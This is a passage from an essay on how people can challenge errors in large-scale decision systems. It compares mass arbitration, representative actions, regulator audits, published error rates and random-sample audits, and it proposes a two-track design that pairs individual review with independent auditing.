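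Suppose a company must pay $2,000 in fees for each case, and 5,000 customers each claim $300. The company faces $10 million in fees over claims worth at most $1.5 million. Settling with everyone for $500 each would cost $2.5 million, which is more than the claims are worth but a quarter of the fees. This calculation is the same whether or not the claims are valid, so a lawyer with 5,000 invented grievances has as much leverage as one with 5,000 cheated customers.

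Companies have found it hard to object to arbitration procedures they chose themselves. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers, as its own contract required. Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement for consumers in 2021, after about 75,000 people filed claims over its Echo speakers.

Arbitration providers have since changed their rules. In January 2024 the American Arbitration Association introduced a flat fee for starting a mass case and postponed most of the fees for each claim, which weakens the pressure to settle immediately. Some procedures decide a few test cases, called bellwethers, first. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes a court ruling that one such process was unconscionable under California law. The decisions in three test cases governed all the remaining claims, although the other claimants had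 no notice of those cases, no part in them and no right to obtain the company's evidence. The rights of appeal were also unequal.

Test cases can save everyone a lot of money, but the company shouldn't control which ones go first. A random draw would prevent either side from choosing, and claimants outside the sample should be able to argue that their own cases differ.

### Four ways to challenge a system

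| | Who can start it | How someone can game it | What an individual receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative action | Affected people or a group acting for them | The organisation buys off the lead claimant, or lawyers settle cheaply to collect their fee | A share of the money, often years later |
| Regulator's audit | The regulator | The organisation tidies the files it expects the regulator to see | Usually nothing directly |
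| Published error rate | The organisation, or a legislature that requires it | The organisation defines errors leniently | Information she can use in her own appeal |
| Sampling with automatic correction | An independent auditor, on a fixed schedule | The organisation takes a narrow view of which cases are similar | A corrected decision, even if she never appealed |

Representative actions are the only one of these that affected people can start themselves, so they matter most when a regulator is timid or friendly with the organisation. They are spreading to bodies that used to hear only individual cases, such as the US veterans court, which agreed in August 2018 to hear class actions over system-wide problems (American Constitution Society, 2018). The danger is that a bad settlement binds people who had no say in it. In Australia a judge has to approve the terms, and before Beach approved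 the Robodebt settlement he also received an analysis from independent lawyers, called contradictors. Even so, $35 million of the compensation went to the company that funded the litigation.

Audits and published rates do not require anyone to bring a claim, but they can encourage concealment. Klonick cites research by Ethan Bernstein, who found that factory workers under closer observation became better at hiding what they did. An auditor can reduce this problem by drawing the sample only after the decisions are final, so nobody knows in advance which files to tidy.

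Automatic correction does the most for people who don't appeal. Suppose the auditor finds that 20 of the lender's 40 wrong decisions, or 5% of the sample, treated loans that one bank had closed as still open. About 5,000 applicants a year probably have the same error. The lender can get a list of closed loans from the bank and reconsider every affected refusal. This correction is also hard to game because it relies on the bank's records, but it works only for errors that such records show.

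### A two-track design

The strongest proposal keeps both kinds of challenge. In *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) consider American courts where banks, landlords and government agencies, nearly always represented by lawyers, bring cases against people who have none. These people already have a right to a hearing, but many can't use it effectively. Marcus and colleagues would have judges ask the questions a lawyer would have asked, and would require court systems to monitor and reduce their own errors.

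They find support in *Turner v. Rogers*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about a father jailed for not paying child support. The justices held that he had no automatic right to a free lawyer, but the court needed other safeguards, such as actively finding out whether he could pay. A lender's reviewer could do the same for Ruth by asking whether every loan on her record is still open.

On the first track, Ruth would get one free review of each refusal. She would see her record, add her evidence and have a person decide. If she won, the lender would correct her file and reconsider the loan straight away, without waiting for any wider investigation.

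On the second track, an independent auditor would investigate 400 randomly chosen decisions a year and contact the applicants, since some errors don't show in the file. If 28 or more decisions were wrong, the lender would have to find the cause, correct similar cases and defend its rule before an ombudsman. A lender with a true error rate of 10% would reach that limit in about 98% of audits, compared with about one audit in 20 for a lender with a rate of 5%.

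Appeals could also open a systemic investigation, but their number shouldn't decide its outcome. Five successful appeals with the same cause might be enough to start one, and 5,000 would start the same investigation, so an organiser would gain very little by recruiting more people to appeal. The lender couldn't end the investigation by settling those five appeals. A consumer group with good evidence could also go straight to the ombudsman, without finding thousands of people to file.

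How much effort should go into each track depends on the decision. Douek estimated that Facebook had removed about 300,000 posts during the interview with Hendrix. No platform can give each of those a careful hearing, so it makes sense to combine a quick individual review with a demanding audit. Someone who loses a benefit or a home needs much more from individual review, because a lower error rate next year won't restore what she lost.

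A challenge to the whole system matters more than an individual appeal to Maria, the engineer whose application scored badly because of her graduation year. A reviewer applying the employer's rule to her case would reach the same result. An auditor could show that the rule marks down everyone her age, but by then somebody else would have the job. The employer should therefore have to do more than fix the rule, for example by offering each qualified person it wrongly screened out an interview for the next suitable post.
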